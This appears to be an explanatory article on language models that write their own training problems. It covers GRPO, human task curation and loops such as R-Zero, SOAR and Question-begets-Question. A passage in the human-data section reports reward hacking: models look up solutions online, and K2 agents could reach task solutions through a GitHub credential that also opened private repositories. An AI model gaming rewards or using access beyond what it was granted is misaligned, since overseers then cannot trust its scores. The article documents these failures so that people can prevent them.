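# Models that write their own training problems, and whether this is a step toward recursive self-improvement

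## How language models are trained and what people contribute

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it in stages, and at nearly every stage people decide what it learns from. In a curriculum loop, software does part of this work. A model writes new problems based on how the model being trained did on the last batch, and training continues on the new problems. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can write such problems, calls this automation a key step toward recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements.

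### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training starts with pretraining. The network processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next. Most developers keep the details private, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the technical report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, discloses them. The largest of the six has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, then on a further 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens.

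At this stage, people mainly select the training text. They collect and clean it, remove duplicates and harmful content, and set the proportion of each kind of text. The K2 Team chose its proportions by predicting how well a model trained on each candidate mix would score on standard tests at full scale.

Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training models on small budgets, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may respond with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

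In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. The demonstrations come from people or from a stronger model, and a model that imitates them perfectly only matches the demonstrator. The model can also learn to imitate an action without learning the reason for it. Verma fine-tuned a model on examples of people using a search engine, many of whom searched a second time when the first results were poor. Given a real question, the model searched once and answered even though the results were mediocre.

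Many developers add preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This mostly shapes helpfulness and tone. Developers often skip this training where a program can check whether an answer is right.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself instead of learning from demonstrations of how to solve them. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score comes from a verifier, which is any means of checking whether an answer is correct, such as a program that compares a number with a reference answer or a suite of tests that runs the model's code. In the usual setup, as *Explorer-Zero* (2026) defines it, the verifier gives each finished attempt a 0 or a 1, and training raises the average score over a set of tasks. The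 model now produces the solutions, but people still supply the verifier and have typically curated the tasks.

A raw score is hard to learn from, because 0.7 might be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. An older method trains a second network, roughly as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the model's other answers to the same problem as the comparison. It works as follows:

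1. Take one problem and sample several complete answers from the current model. The K2 Team sampled between 8 and 128 per problem, depending on the subject.
2. Run the verifier on each answer to get its reward, *r*.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A cap limits how far one update can push any token.
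5. Repeat with the updated model.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one answer in eight is correct, the average falls to 0.125, and the correct answer gets about +2.6 while each wrong one gets about −0.4. A correct answer therefore changes the model much more when correct answers are rare.

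When every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The K2 Team discards such groups. A problem's usefulness therefore depends on its pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that the verifier accepts. The same problem can be useful for one model and useless for another, or for the same model a month later. In Verma's first run, an extreme case, the model could not yet produce a single acceptable attempt, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 training steps.

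Two results from the same book suggest that this method has limits. In one run, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because training optimizes whatever the verifier measures, including its mistakes. In another comparison, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve without expanding the range it could solve. Verma worked with only a few processors, so this is weak evidence about training at the largest labs, but the same doubt applies to any loop that relies on reinforcement learning.

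### Synthetic data and curriculum learning

Synthetic data is training data that a program or model generated. Ordinary training already uses a lot of it. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens for pretraining alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the stages after pretraining are highly labour-intensive, and synthetic data is making them less so.

Generating problems takes more care than generating text because each problem needs a checkable answer. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a blog essay on training tasks, lists several techniques. One starts from a desired output and works backward to a question that produces it. Another builds a network of linked facts and generates questions that require following several links to answer. In both cases, people design the procedure and decide which problems to keep. This filtering matters because repeatedly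 training a model on its own unfiltered output can degrade the model, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Curriculum learning is the practice of choosing and ordering training problems. In its basic form, the model gets easier problems first and harder ones later. AI companies now follow the same idea more loosely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build training tasks for them. One said they wanted a mix of tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As training continues, the model starts to pass some of the 0% tasks, and once it passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace that task with a harder one.

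Developers can use either technique without the other. They can generate a million synthetic problems without checking what is difficult for the model, or build a curriculum entirely from problems that people wrote.

### How a human data team works

For models that act as agents, using tools and running code over many steps, the unit of training data is a task. A task consists of an instruction, an environment the model can act in (such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program), and a verifier. According to Luo and colleagues, teams today produce these tasks in four steps. They run the model on a benchmark, read the transcripts, write new tasks that target the model's failures, and check each task for difficulty and quality before delivering it.

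People choose which kind of work to test a model on, then read the transcripts to decide whether each failure was caused by the model or by a flaw in the task. Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering tasks to AI labs, expects its engineers to explain in detail why leading models fail at each task they submit. The company's account of the job gives examples of both kinds of failure. In one, a model writes fixed English text into an application built for several languages, ignoring the conventions of the existing code, which is a weakness worth training on. In another, the model fails because the verifier looked for a particular parameter name that nothing in the task revealed, so the failure does not show a weakness in the model.

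The writer of the new task must find a different situation that provokes the same mistake. If the writer changes only the names and numbers in the old problem, the model has nothing new to work out. The writer must also decide what counts as a correct result and write a verifier to check for it. Mechanize combines automatic tests with a written list of criteria that another model applies. Tests are dependable, but they require the instructions to spell out too much. A model can judge a wider range of solutions, but it doesn't always judge the same solution the same way.

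To check how hard a task is, the team has the model attempt it many times. Several people told Barber and Denain they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, so one startup founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

The quality check is mainly meant to catch reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the work. The model might look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the same code. Developers can easily make this possible by accident. The K2 Team gave its training environments a credential for the code-hosting site GitHub so that agents could make more requests, then discovered that the credential also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their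 tasks.

The last decision, which the team makes before training, is whether to accept the task. A training run uses a whole batch of tasks and produces one score for the batch, so the team can't tell from it how much each task contributed. Teams therefore agree on acceptance criteria in advance and judge each task against them. These criteria rest partly on unproven assumptions. Luo and colleagues note that they assumed, but did not test, that a task which exposes a weakness also yields data that repairs it.

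This procedure is slow. At Mechanize, which has around 35 staff, one engineer takes each task from idea to submission in roughly a week and spends most of that time fixing the verifier. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. The K2 Team trained one of its specialist models on 5,600 tasks from an automated pipeline. One engineer making a task a week would need more than a century to produce that many. The comparison is rough, since Mechanize's tasks are probably harder, but it helps explain why developers want to automate the work.

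Money alone does not remove the limit. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year, and they expect such spending to remain far below what labs spend on computing power. Their interviewees said the bottleneck was management. One founder told them that finding experts is manageable but supervising them and controlling quality is hard, partly because contractors may secretly hand the work to a language model. Each new field also needs its own specialists, because someone has to know what a correct tax filing or protein analysis looks like.

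Today's process already uses AI. Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves and spend most of their time directing coding agents, which implement features, write tests and analyze transcripts of other agents' attempts. A fully automated loop would mostly have to replace human judgment about which failures matter, what counts as correct and whether a task is fit to use.

### History: 2009 to 2022

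The ideas behind curriculum loops predate current systems. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the term "curriculum learning" to machine learning. They showed that a model could train faster and perform better when people arranged its examples from easy to hard beforehand.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In all three games, the rules determined who won.

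Two methods from 2022 brought language models closer to producing their own training data. STaR, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, train on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat the cycle. Self-Instruct, by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, had a model write the instructions as well as the responses. The model started from 175 examples written by people and generated about 52,000 new instructions for fine-tuning.

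## What counts as a self-generated curriculum

In Self-Instruct, the model's success or failure on early instructions had no effect on which ones it wrote later. A curriculum loop adds that dependence. Let *M*(*t*) be the model after *t* rounds of training, and *D*(*t*) the batch of problems made for it in that round. The loop repeats two steps:

*D*(*t*) = *g*(results of *M*(*t*))

*M*(*t*+1) = Train(*M*(*t*), *D*(*t*))

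Here *g* is the whole procedure that turns the model's results into new problems with checkable answers, and Train is usually reinforcement learning. The retrained model attempts the new problems, and those attempts are the results that *g* uses in the next round.

"Results" means scored attempts at problems, not the unfiltered output that can lead to model collapse.

Some loops change the second step. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model writes programs and learns to predict what they print. Each round starts again from the original model and trains it on all the problems collected so far, as STaR did.

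The equations leave open who does the work, which divides into five jobs:

1. Solving: the model being trained, called the solver, attempts the problems. Only this job always belongs to that model.
2. Diagnosing: someone or something works out from the attempts what the solver should practise. A count of correct answers can be enough, while the system DiagEvo uses an outside diagnostician.
3. Writing problems: the writer, or challenger, can be a person, the solver itself, a separately trained copy of it, or a different model.
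4. Supplying answers: in *The Frontier Must Grow*, an interpreter runs each program and records what it prints. Absolute Zero also relies on running code. Other loops use a stronger model's answer or the solver's own most common answer.
5. Deciding when to stop: someone has to choose the number of rounds, because more rounds can make the model worse.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on answers they had generated themselves. Over three rounds, the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores. Whoever decides when to stop therefore needs a trustworthy test, which usually means questions and answers from outside the training loop.

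A loop is more self-driven when the solver does more of these jobs. It is least self-driven when AI agents design the training data for another model, which only solves the problems.

### Methods that resemble a curriculum loop

Synthetic data that is generated only once lacks the feedback that a self-generated curriculum gets from the model's performance. To train Phi-1, a small coding model, researchers had the larger model GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python tutorials and exercises. They finalized this material before training began, so Phi-1's mistakes could not change it.

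In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. For reasoning tasks, the teacher writes out its reasoning for each question, and the small model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer (*Ladders of Thought*, 2026). Developers can combine this with feedback. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) analyses an algorithm that trains each new model on the questions earlier models got wrong, and proves that in a simplified setting this needs exponentially less worked reasoning from the teacher. The earlier models' results determine which questions the next model studies, but the algorithm doesn't write new questions.

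The same is true of the Self-Evolving Curriculum, despite its name. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of problems sorted into categories, such as difficulty levels. Its algorithm treats the choice of category as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. In place of a payout, the algorithm estimates how much the model learns from a category, using the average absolute value of the advantage. With right-or-wrong scoring under GRPO, that average equals 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a problem with pass rate *p*, and is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

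After every training step, the algorithm updates its estimate of how much the model learns from each category and draws more of the next batch from categories with high estimates. It has to keep updating these estimates because the model may learn a lot from a category today but nothing once it has mastered that category.

On number puzzles harder than any in training, a model with 3 billion weights scored 54.2% with this method, 47.9% when problems came in random order, and 32.1% when they came in a fixed order from easy to hard. A model with 7 billion weights did slightly better with random order (56.6%) than with the new method (55.5%). The gains on the competition exam AIME 2024 are large in relative terms, but the smaller model's rise from 7.5% to 10% is less than one extra question on a 30-question paper. The method also can't add topics that the problem set lacks, so a model trained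 on a set without geometry never practises geometry.

*TTCS* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) writes new problems, but bases them on the questions of a particular exam. The system receives the exam's questions without the answers and starts with two copies of the same pretrained model. One copy, the synthesizer, writes variants of each exam question. The other, the solver, trains on both the variants and the originals, treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. The synthesizer also trains, earning the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers to a variant agree and losing reward for near-copies.

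TTCS satisfies both equations, but it takes its topics from the exam, whereas a general curriculum loop would look for the solver's weaknesses in any topic. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, the average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.3 to 41.5, compared with 36.6 for training on the exam questions alone. The model was scored on the same questions it practised on, so these results are weak evidence of general ability. There was some transfer to other questions, as practising on one benchmark of moderate difficulty raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 7.1% to 12.9%.

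The variants were also uneven in quality. Yang, Xiang and colleagues trace one AIME question about the 13th roots of unity through successive rounds and present the series as growing in sophistication. The tenth-round variant is to find the sum of all 13 roots, which is always zero. By the fifteenth round, the synthesizer had produced a problem unrelated to roots of unity, which was to count the ways to write 2025 as a sum of three squares.

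### A worked example: Question-begets-Question

In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a curriculum loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model from 2024. The problems again came from AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is an integer. They held back the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026 as a test and used 1,005 older ones as raw material. Before the loop, the model got 5.6% of its attempts at the test right, a measure called pass@1.

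Before the loop began, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, which raised the score to 9.5%. Each round then went as follows:

1. The solver attempts each problem 16 times, and a script sorts the problems into four bands: always right (16 correct), mostly right (8 to 15), sometimes right (1 to 7) and never right (0). The paper calls this count pass@16, a term that usually means the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.
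2. The mostly-right problems become seeds for new ones. In the first round, 133 of the 1,005 qualified.
3. For each seed, GPT-5-mini picks three of five transformations that the researchers designed, then writes a new problem and its answer for each. One transformation reverses the question. A seed might ask how many positive whole-number solutions an equation has, and its variant asks which equation of that form has exactly five.
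4. The solver attempts each new problem 16 times, and the script selects 300, favouring those with close to eight correct attempts.
5. The solver trains on these 300 with GRPO for 150 steps, using only the problem statements and final answers.
6. The retrained solver attempts the 300 again. Those now in the mostly-right band become the next seeds, and the script drops the rest.

The researchers fixed the number of rounds at 20 in advance and didn't use the test to decide when to stop. The solver finished at 16.5%. Reinforcement learning on the original problems alone reached 11.5%, in a much shorter run. Adding 5,000 variants that GPT-5-mini wrote in one go, without feedback, raised the score to 12.1%.

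The choice of seed problems made a large difference. When Bao and colleagues reran the loop with seed problems that the solver sometimes got right, the score rose faster at first, then fell back to 11.4%. Their explanation is that variants of hard problems are often too hard for the solver to get right even once, so they provide no training signal.

They also trained a model on the same 6,000 problems in shuffled order, and it reached 14.4%. They credit the remaining two points to the curriculum. This comparison isolates the order of the problems, but it doesn't measure the value of writing problems in response to the solver's results, because the shuffled problems came from the same loop. Two points on a 60-question test is little more than one question, and each score comes from a single training run that they tested three times. A few more training runs would make this suggestive result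 much stronger.

### When another model writes the problems

In Question-begets-Question, the solver attempts the problems, and a fixed rule makes a diagnosis from its pass counts. GPT-5-mini writes the problems and their answers. Whether such a loop counts as self-generated depends on which of these tasks the solver must do itself.

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement broadly. The definition requires autonomy, meaning that no person has to label or correct data while the loop runs, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the last. It allows teacher models and outside verifiers. Question-begets-Question qualifies under this definition. Yang, Xiang and colleagues set a stricter standard when they call TTCS fully autonomous because it uses no stronger model.

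Bao and colleagues argue that their gains aren't distillation, because during the loop the solver never sees GPT-5-mini's reasoning and must reach each answer on its own. That is a fair point about the loop, but GPT-5-mini still supplies information about which problems make sense and what their answers are. Its worked solutions also produced 3.9 of the 10.8 points gained overall, before the loop started.

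Question-begets-Question is best described as a curriculum loop but not a closed one, because the problems, answers and rewards do not all come from the model being trained. The solver's results steer the curriculum, but GPT-5-mini generates it. After 20 rounds the solver is better at competition mathematics, while GPT-5-mini's ability to write problems has not changed.

In TTCS, the synthesizer, which writes the problems, improves along with the solver, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Yang, Xiang and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-weight synthesizer with a frozen 14-billion-weight model. Compared with training on exam questions alone, the larger synthesizer added 2.7 points across three benchmarks, while the smaller, adapting one added 5.3. The smaller model was also a mathematics specialist and the larger a general-purpose model, so adaptation may not explain the whole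 difference. However, freezing the small synthesizer also lowered the solver's scores, by 2.9 to 7.5 points depending on the benchmark.

### How a loop compares with human curation

The clearest difference is price. Human-made tasks cost hundreds of dollars or more, and Chinese suppliers charge similar amounts for some kinds of data. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, puts the price of one record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440). Bao and colleagues paid about $7 a round for GPT-5-mini, or around two cents per problem they used.

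| | Human curation | Curriculum loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200 to $2,000 per task | About two cents per problem in Question-begets-Question, plus computing |
| Speed of adaptation | About a week per task at Mechanize | About 90 minutes per round of 300 problems, including training |
| Coverage | Any field where experts are available, including office work | Mostly mathematics and code, and narrow without human examples |
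| Correctness of answers | People check them, but errors still get through | Strong when a program computes the answer, weaker when a model supplies it |
| Who can inspect the data | Writers, reviewers and the buyer | The developer's staff, though usually too much to read in full |

The prices are for different kinds of task. A competition problem needs only a statement and an integer answer, whereas many of the tasks that companies buy include a working software environment and a purpose-built verifier. Developers also pay for the computing needed to train on each task. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that this comes to around $2,400 per task in a reinforcement learning run, so a faulty task would be expensive even if it was free to make.

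Human curation clearly covers a wider range of tasks than models do on their own. Barber and Denain found growing demand for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, while Yu and colleagues found in a literature survey that research on self-play, in which models generate their own training experience, is concentrated in subjects with easily checked answers. Yu and colleagues also asked several leading models to write 1,000 training questions each without examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0, while the 175 tasks that people wrote for Self-Instruct scored 20.0. When a model received examples drawn from across those human tasks, its questions scored 29.1, which suggests that a model can considerably extend the range of human-written material.

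Human reviewers can miss many flawed tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that people screened for quality, and developers long used it to test models. According to 硅星人, OpenAI has stopped using it, and a check of 138 of its tasks found substantive problems in 59.4%. Those 138 may not be typical of the rest, but that rate is high for tasks that had already passed human review.

Question-begets-Question does not independently check GPT-5-mini's answers. It still filters out some wrong answers by accident, because the script skips problems where none of the solver's attempts match GPT-5-mini's answer, and the solver will probably never match a wrong one. But if both models make the same mistake, the solver trains on the error.

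Outsiders rarely see either human-made tasks or the problems a loop generates. Labs sometimes pay for exclusive use of human-made tasks, and two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain estimated that this raises the price to four to five times the normal level. Inside the company, though, at least one person has worked through each human-made task in detail. A loop's problems are ordinary text that staff could read just as easily, but reading all 300 within a 90-minute round would leave a reviewer 18 seconds for each.

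## Choosing problems of the right difficulty

A curriculum loop can produce hundreds of problems in a round, but under GRPO the solver learns only from those it solves on some attempts but not others. If all its attempts at a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that most existing reinforcement learning methods for language models share this limitation.

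### How likely a problem is to be useful

Suppose the solver has a pass rate of *p* on some problem and makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When a solver passes a problem half the time, about 99% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain at least one success and one failure. That share falls to 34% at a pass rate of 95% and to 8% at a pass rate of 1%, where more than nine in ten groups would waste the computing used on them.

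Making more attempts at each problem widens the range of useful pass rates. With 128 attempts, a problem with a 1% pass rate produces both successes and failures 72% of the time, but this takes 16 times the compute of 8 attempts. This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept tasks with a pass rate of 2% or 3%. At 2%, 64 attempts include at least one success about 73% of the time.

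A good set of problems becomes less useful as the solver improves. By the same formula, when the solver's pass rate on a problem climbs from 50% to 95%, the chance of a mixed group of eight falls by two-thirds. *Frontier Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses this with procedural generators, programs that produce problems from adjustable settings. During training, an algorithm searches for the settings that currently give informative problems. This works where someone can write such a program. A curriculum loop with a language model as challenger can cover more kinds of problem, but the challenger has to learn what the right difficulty is.

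### R-Zero: rewarding the challenger for uncertainty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, turn difficulty into a reward. They start with two copies of one pretrained model, a challenger and a solver, and train them in alternation. R-Zero is a closed loop, with no human-written problems or answers. The questions are all mathematical, because short, definite answers are easy to compare. Each round goes as follows:

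1. The researchers freeze the solver and train the challenger with GRPO. The solver answers each of the challenger's questions ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The challenger earns a reward based on the solver's self-consistency, *c*, which is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label. The reward is 1 − 2|*c* − ½|. If five answers match, the reward is 1. If seven match it is 0.6, and if all ten match it is 0.
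3. A penalty discourages repetition. Software groups similarly worded questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards, so if a quarter of the batch are near-copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25. The total never goes below zero.
4. The researchers freeze the challenger, which writes 8,000 questions. They keep those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
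5. The solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO for 15 steps, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The filter in step 4 fits the formula well. It accepts problems on which the solver matches the pseudo-label 30% to 70% of the time. At either end of that range, a group of eight answers is mixed about 94% of the time.

R-Zero's gains came mostly at the start. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, began with an average score of 42.6 on a set of mathematics benchmarks. It scored 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. The cause of the decline isn't settled, though the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds.

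The challenger learned to write harder questions. The solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of first-round questions correctly and 47% of third-round ones, judged against GPT-4o's answers. How much the challenger's training helped depended on the model. When Huang and colleagues left the challenger untrained, the 4-billion-weight solver made roughly a third of the gain it made with a trained challenger, while an 8-billion-weight solver made about two-thirds. The larger model therefore gained more from practising on its own filtered questions than from having a challenger that adapted to it.

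Removing either safeguard against bad questions lowered the 4-billion-weight model's scores. Without the repetition penalty, its mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Without the filter, its mathematics score fell to 47.4 and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

The same model scored 49.0 when trained on human-labelled mathematics problems, almost exactly what it scored with R-Zero, which used none. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems raised the score to 51.3. A self-generated curriculum can therefore replace an ordinary set of mathematics problems, at least for a small model and a few rounds.

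### SOAR: rewarding the challenger for the solver's progress

Self-consistency near 50% is only a proxy for a problem's usefulness. A confusing question can split the solver's answers just as a clear but difficult one does, and practising on either may not help with the problems a developer cares about. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the challenger for how much the solver improves.

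Their system, SOAR, again starts with two copies of one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They tested it on problems where ordinary reinforcement learning has almost no correct answers to reinforce. From collections of competition mathematics, they kept only the problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, then split these into training and test halves. The MATH collection yielded 359 problems for training and 360 for testing.

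At each step, the challenger writes several sets of 64 problems, with answers. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten updates and then attempt a sample of 64 hard training problems. The challenger's reward for each set is the solver's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, averaged over the four copies.

The researchers normally then discard the copies and return to the earlier solver. But if the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, they keep one of the improved copies as the new starting point and save the problems it trained on. The challenger never receives the hard problems, so the reward is its only information about which exercises help.

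To test how useful the saved problems were, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems that these solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. HARP is another collection of competition problems, which they filtered in the same way.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5% | 6.4% |
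| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems plus those of a challenger rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard problems plus SOAR's | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems plus 128 human-written ones from MATH | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems plus 6,750 human-written ones from MATH | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The original model scores above zero because it may still have a small chance of solving a problem it failed 128 times. Giving the solver four times as many attempts at each hard problem, with no new problems, raised the MATH score only to 12.4%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain SOAR's result. The saved problems also raised the score on OlympiadBench, a third collection that wasn't used to calculate the rewards, from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0%.

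These gains are relevant to Verma's finding that reinforcement learning made a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. SOAR roughly doubled the share of hard problems that the solver could solve at least once in 32 attempts. However, the solver still solved only 1.7% of the MATH problems on a single attempt.

SOAR's lead over the challenger rewarded for difficulty is less certain. On MATH, the standard deviation across runs was 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the alternative, both larger than the gap between the two methods' scores. The alternative's reward also differed from R-Zero's. It gave nothing for problems the solver never solved, and otherwise gave more the less often the solver succeeded. It didn't penalize repetition. One of the three challengers trained this way produced almost useless problems.

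Lack of variety probably contributed. Yu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score. The untrained challenger scored 34.9, the ones rewarded for difficulty scored 10.8, and SOAR's scored 32.0 and 34.7 without any explicit penalty for repetition. When a challenger can earn its reward with one narrow type of question, training does little to push it toward others, whereas SOAR's reward falls once a type of question stops helping.

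The most surprising result is that SOAR's saved problems helped more than those from the challenger rewarded for difficulty, even though fewer of their answers were correct. When Sundaram and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 check SOAR's problems, it judged 63% of the questions to be well posed but only 32.8% of the answers to be fully correct. One problem gives 3 as the value of *x* in an equation that also contains an unknown *y*. For the challenger rewarded for difficulty, 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers conclude that a question's structure and coherence matter more than a correct answer when a solver is stuck.

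That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The two sets of problems differed in variety as well as correctness, and nobody tested the same questions with corrected answers. The result does show that training on a set of problems with mostly wrong answers can still help. But the solver began with almost no successes, practised on at most 256 generated problems and also trained on real ones with correct answers, so the result may not hold for a solver that trains on wrong answers for many rounds.

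SOAR has two drawbacks that R-Zero avoids. It needs hard problems with known answers, so it isn't a closed loop. It also has to train many solvers to score the challenger's problems. One run took 32 high-end processors between 48 and 60 hours and produced 128 to 256 saved problems, or about 6 to 15 processor-hours per problem.

### When an easy-to-hard order helps

Both systems try to keep problems near the limit of the solver's ability, which tends to make them harder as the solver improves. That order is better than a mixture only in some circumstances. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with number puzzles, a fixed order from easy to hard did much worse than a random order.

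Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out conditions under which the order provably helps. They study a simpler loop than GRPO, close to STaR. In each round the model answers *n* questions once, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. If its accuracy is *x*, it keeps about *nx* answers. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so, leaving out a small correction, the guarantee for the next round has this form:

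next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − *C*/√(*nx*)

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and *C* is a constant that depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee must be. A better model keeps more answers, which raises the guarantee for the next round.

In a made-up example where *n* is 2,400, γ is 0.05 and *C* is 10, the guarantee can rise or fall, depending on the model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 30% has a guarantee of 58% after one round, 68% after two and 70% after three, and the guarantee then levels off just below 71%. A model that starts at 5% keeps only 120 answers, and its guarantee drops to 4%.

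For the curriculum, Liu and colleagues compare two schedules with the same number of questions. One moves up a level of difficulty each round, and the other draws from all levels equally in every round. The staged schedule has the better guarantee under these conditions:

- The model starts with enough accuracy to collect useful answers, but not so much that it has little left to learn.
- Each level is moderately harder than the last. If the steps are tiny, the order makes almost no difference. If they are large, the model reaches the next level with too few correct answers to train on.
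- The difference in difficulty between levels stays predictable as the model changes.
- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the range of starting accuracies for which the order provably helps shrinks sharply.

A better guarantee sets a higher minimum for the result, but the actual result could still be worse. The experiments mostly agree with the theory, though. When finding the shortest path through a network, a model with 1 billion weights usually gained most from the staged schedule if its accuracy on the easiest level was about 1.15 to 1.4 times its accuracy on the next. The staged schedule's advantage over a mixture mostly appeared once each round had 2,000 to 3,000 questions.

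In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an existing mathematics dataset and varied how strictly the training moved from easy to medium to hard questions. A partly staged schedule, which kept some questions from every level in each round, beat both a full mixture and strict stages on nine of the ten problem types they report. Its largest gain over the mixture was 17 percentage points. Strict stages did worse than the mixture on four of the ten types. The researchers left out types where the schedule made less than a percentage point of difference, so the average benefit across all mathematics problems would be smaller.

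These experiments suggest that a curriculum loop should keep some easier problems in each batch as the difficulty rises, and that batches can be too small. Question-begets-Question used 300 problems a round, far below the threshold in these experiments, but the threshold may not apply there because it trained with GRPO and took many attempts at each problem.

### AutoDataBench: whether agents can hit a target difficulty

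R-Zero and SOAR generate thousands of short mathematics questions and can discard most of them, but an agentic task takes far more work to write. AutoDataBench, a September 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, measures how well AI agents can write one such task at the right difficulty.

The benchmark has 24 original tasks, eight from each of three collections covering software and terminal work, scientific computing, and office workflows. The target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempts each one six times. An agent then receives the original task and the records of those attempts, and has 45 minutes to write one new task that exposes the same weaknesses. It can run the target model on its drafts. The score is a product of three terms:

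score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if a judging model finds any of eight defects, such as a verifier that accepts wrong answers or a task that only renames things in the original, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model's pass rate on the new task is between 0.125 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Quality, from 0 to 1, reflects how many of the target model's known weak points the new task exposes. Because the terms are multiplied, a task that the target model always solves scores 0, however high its quality.

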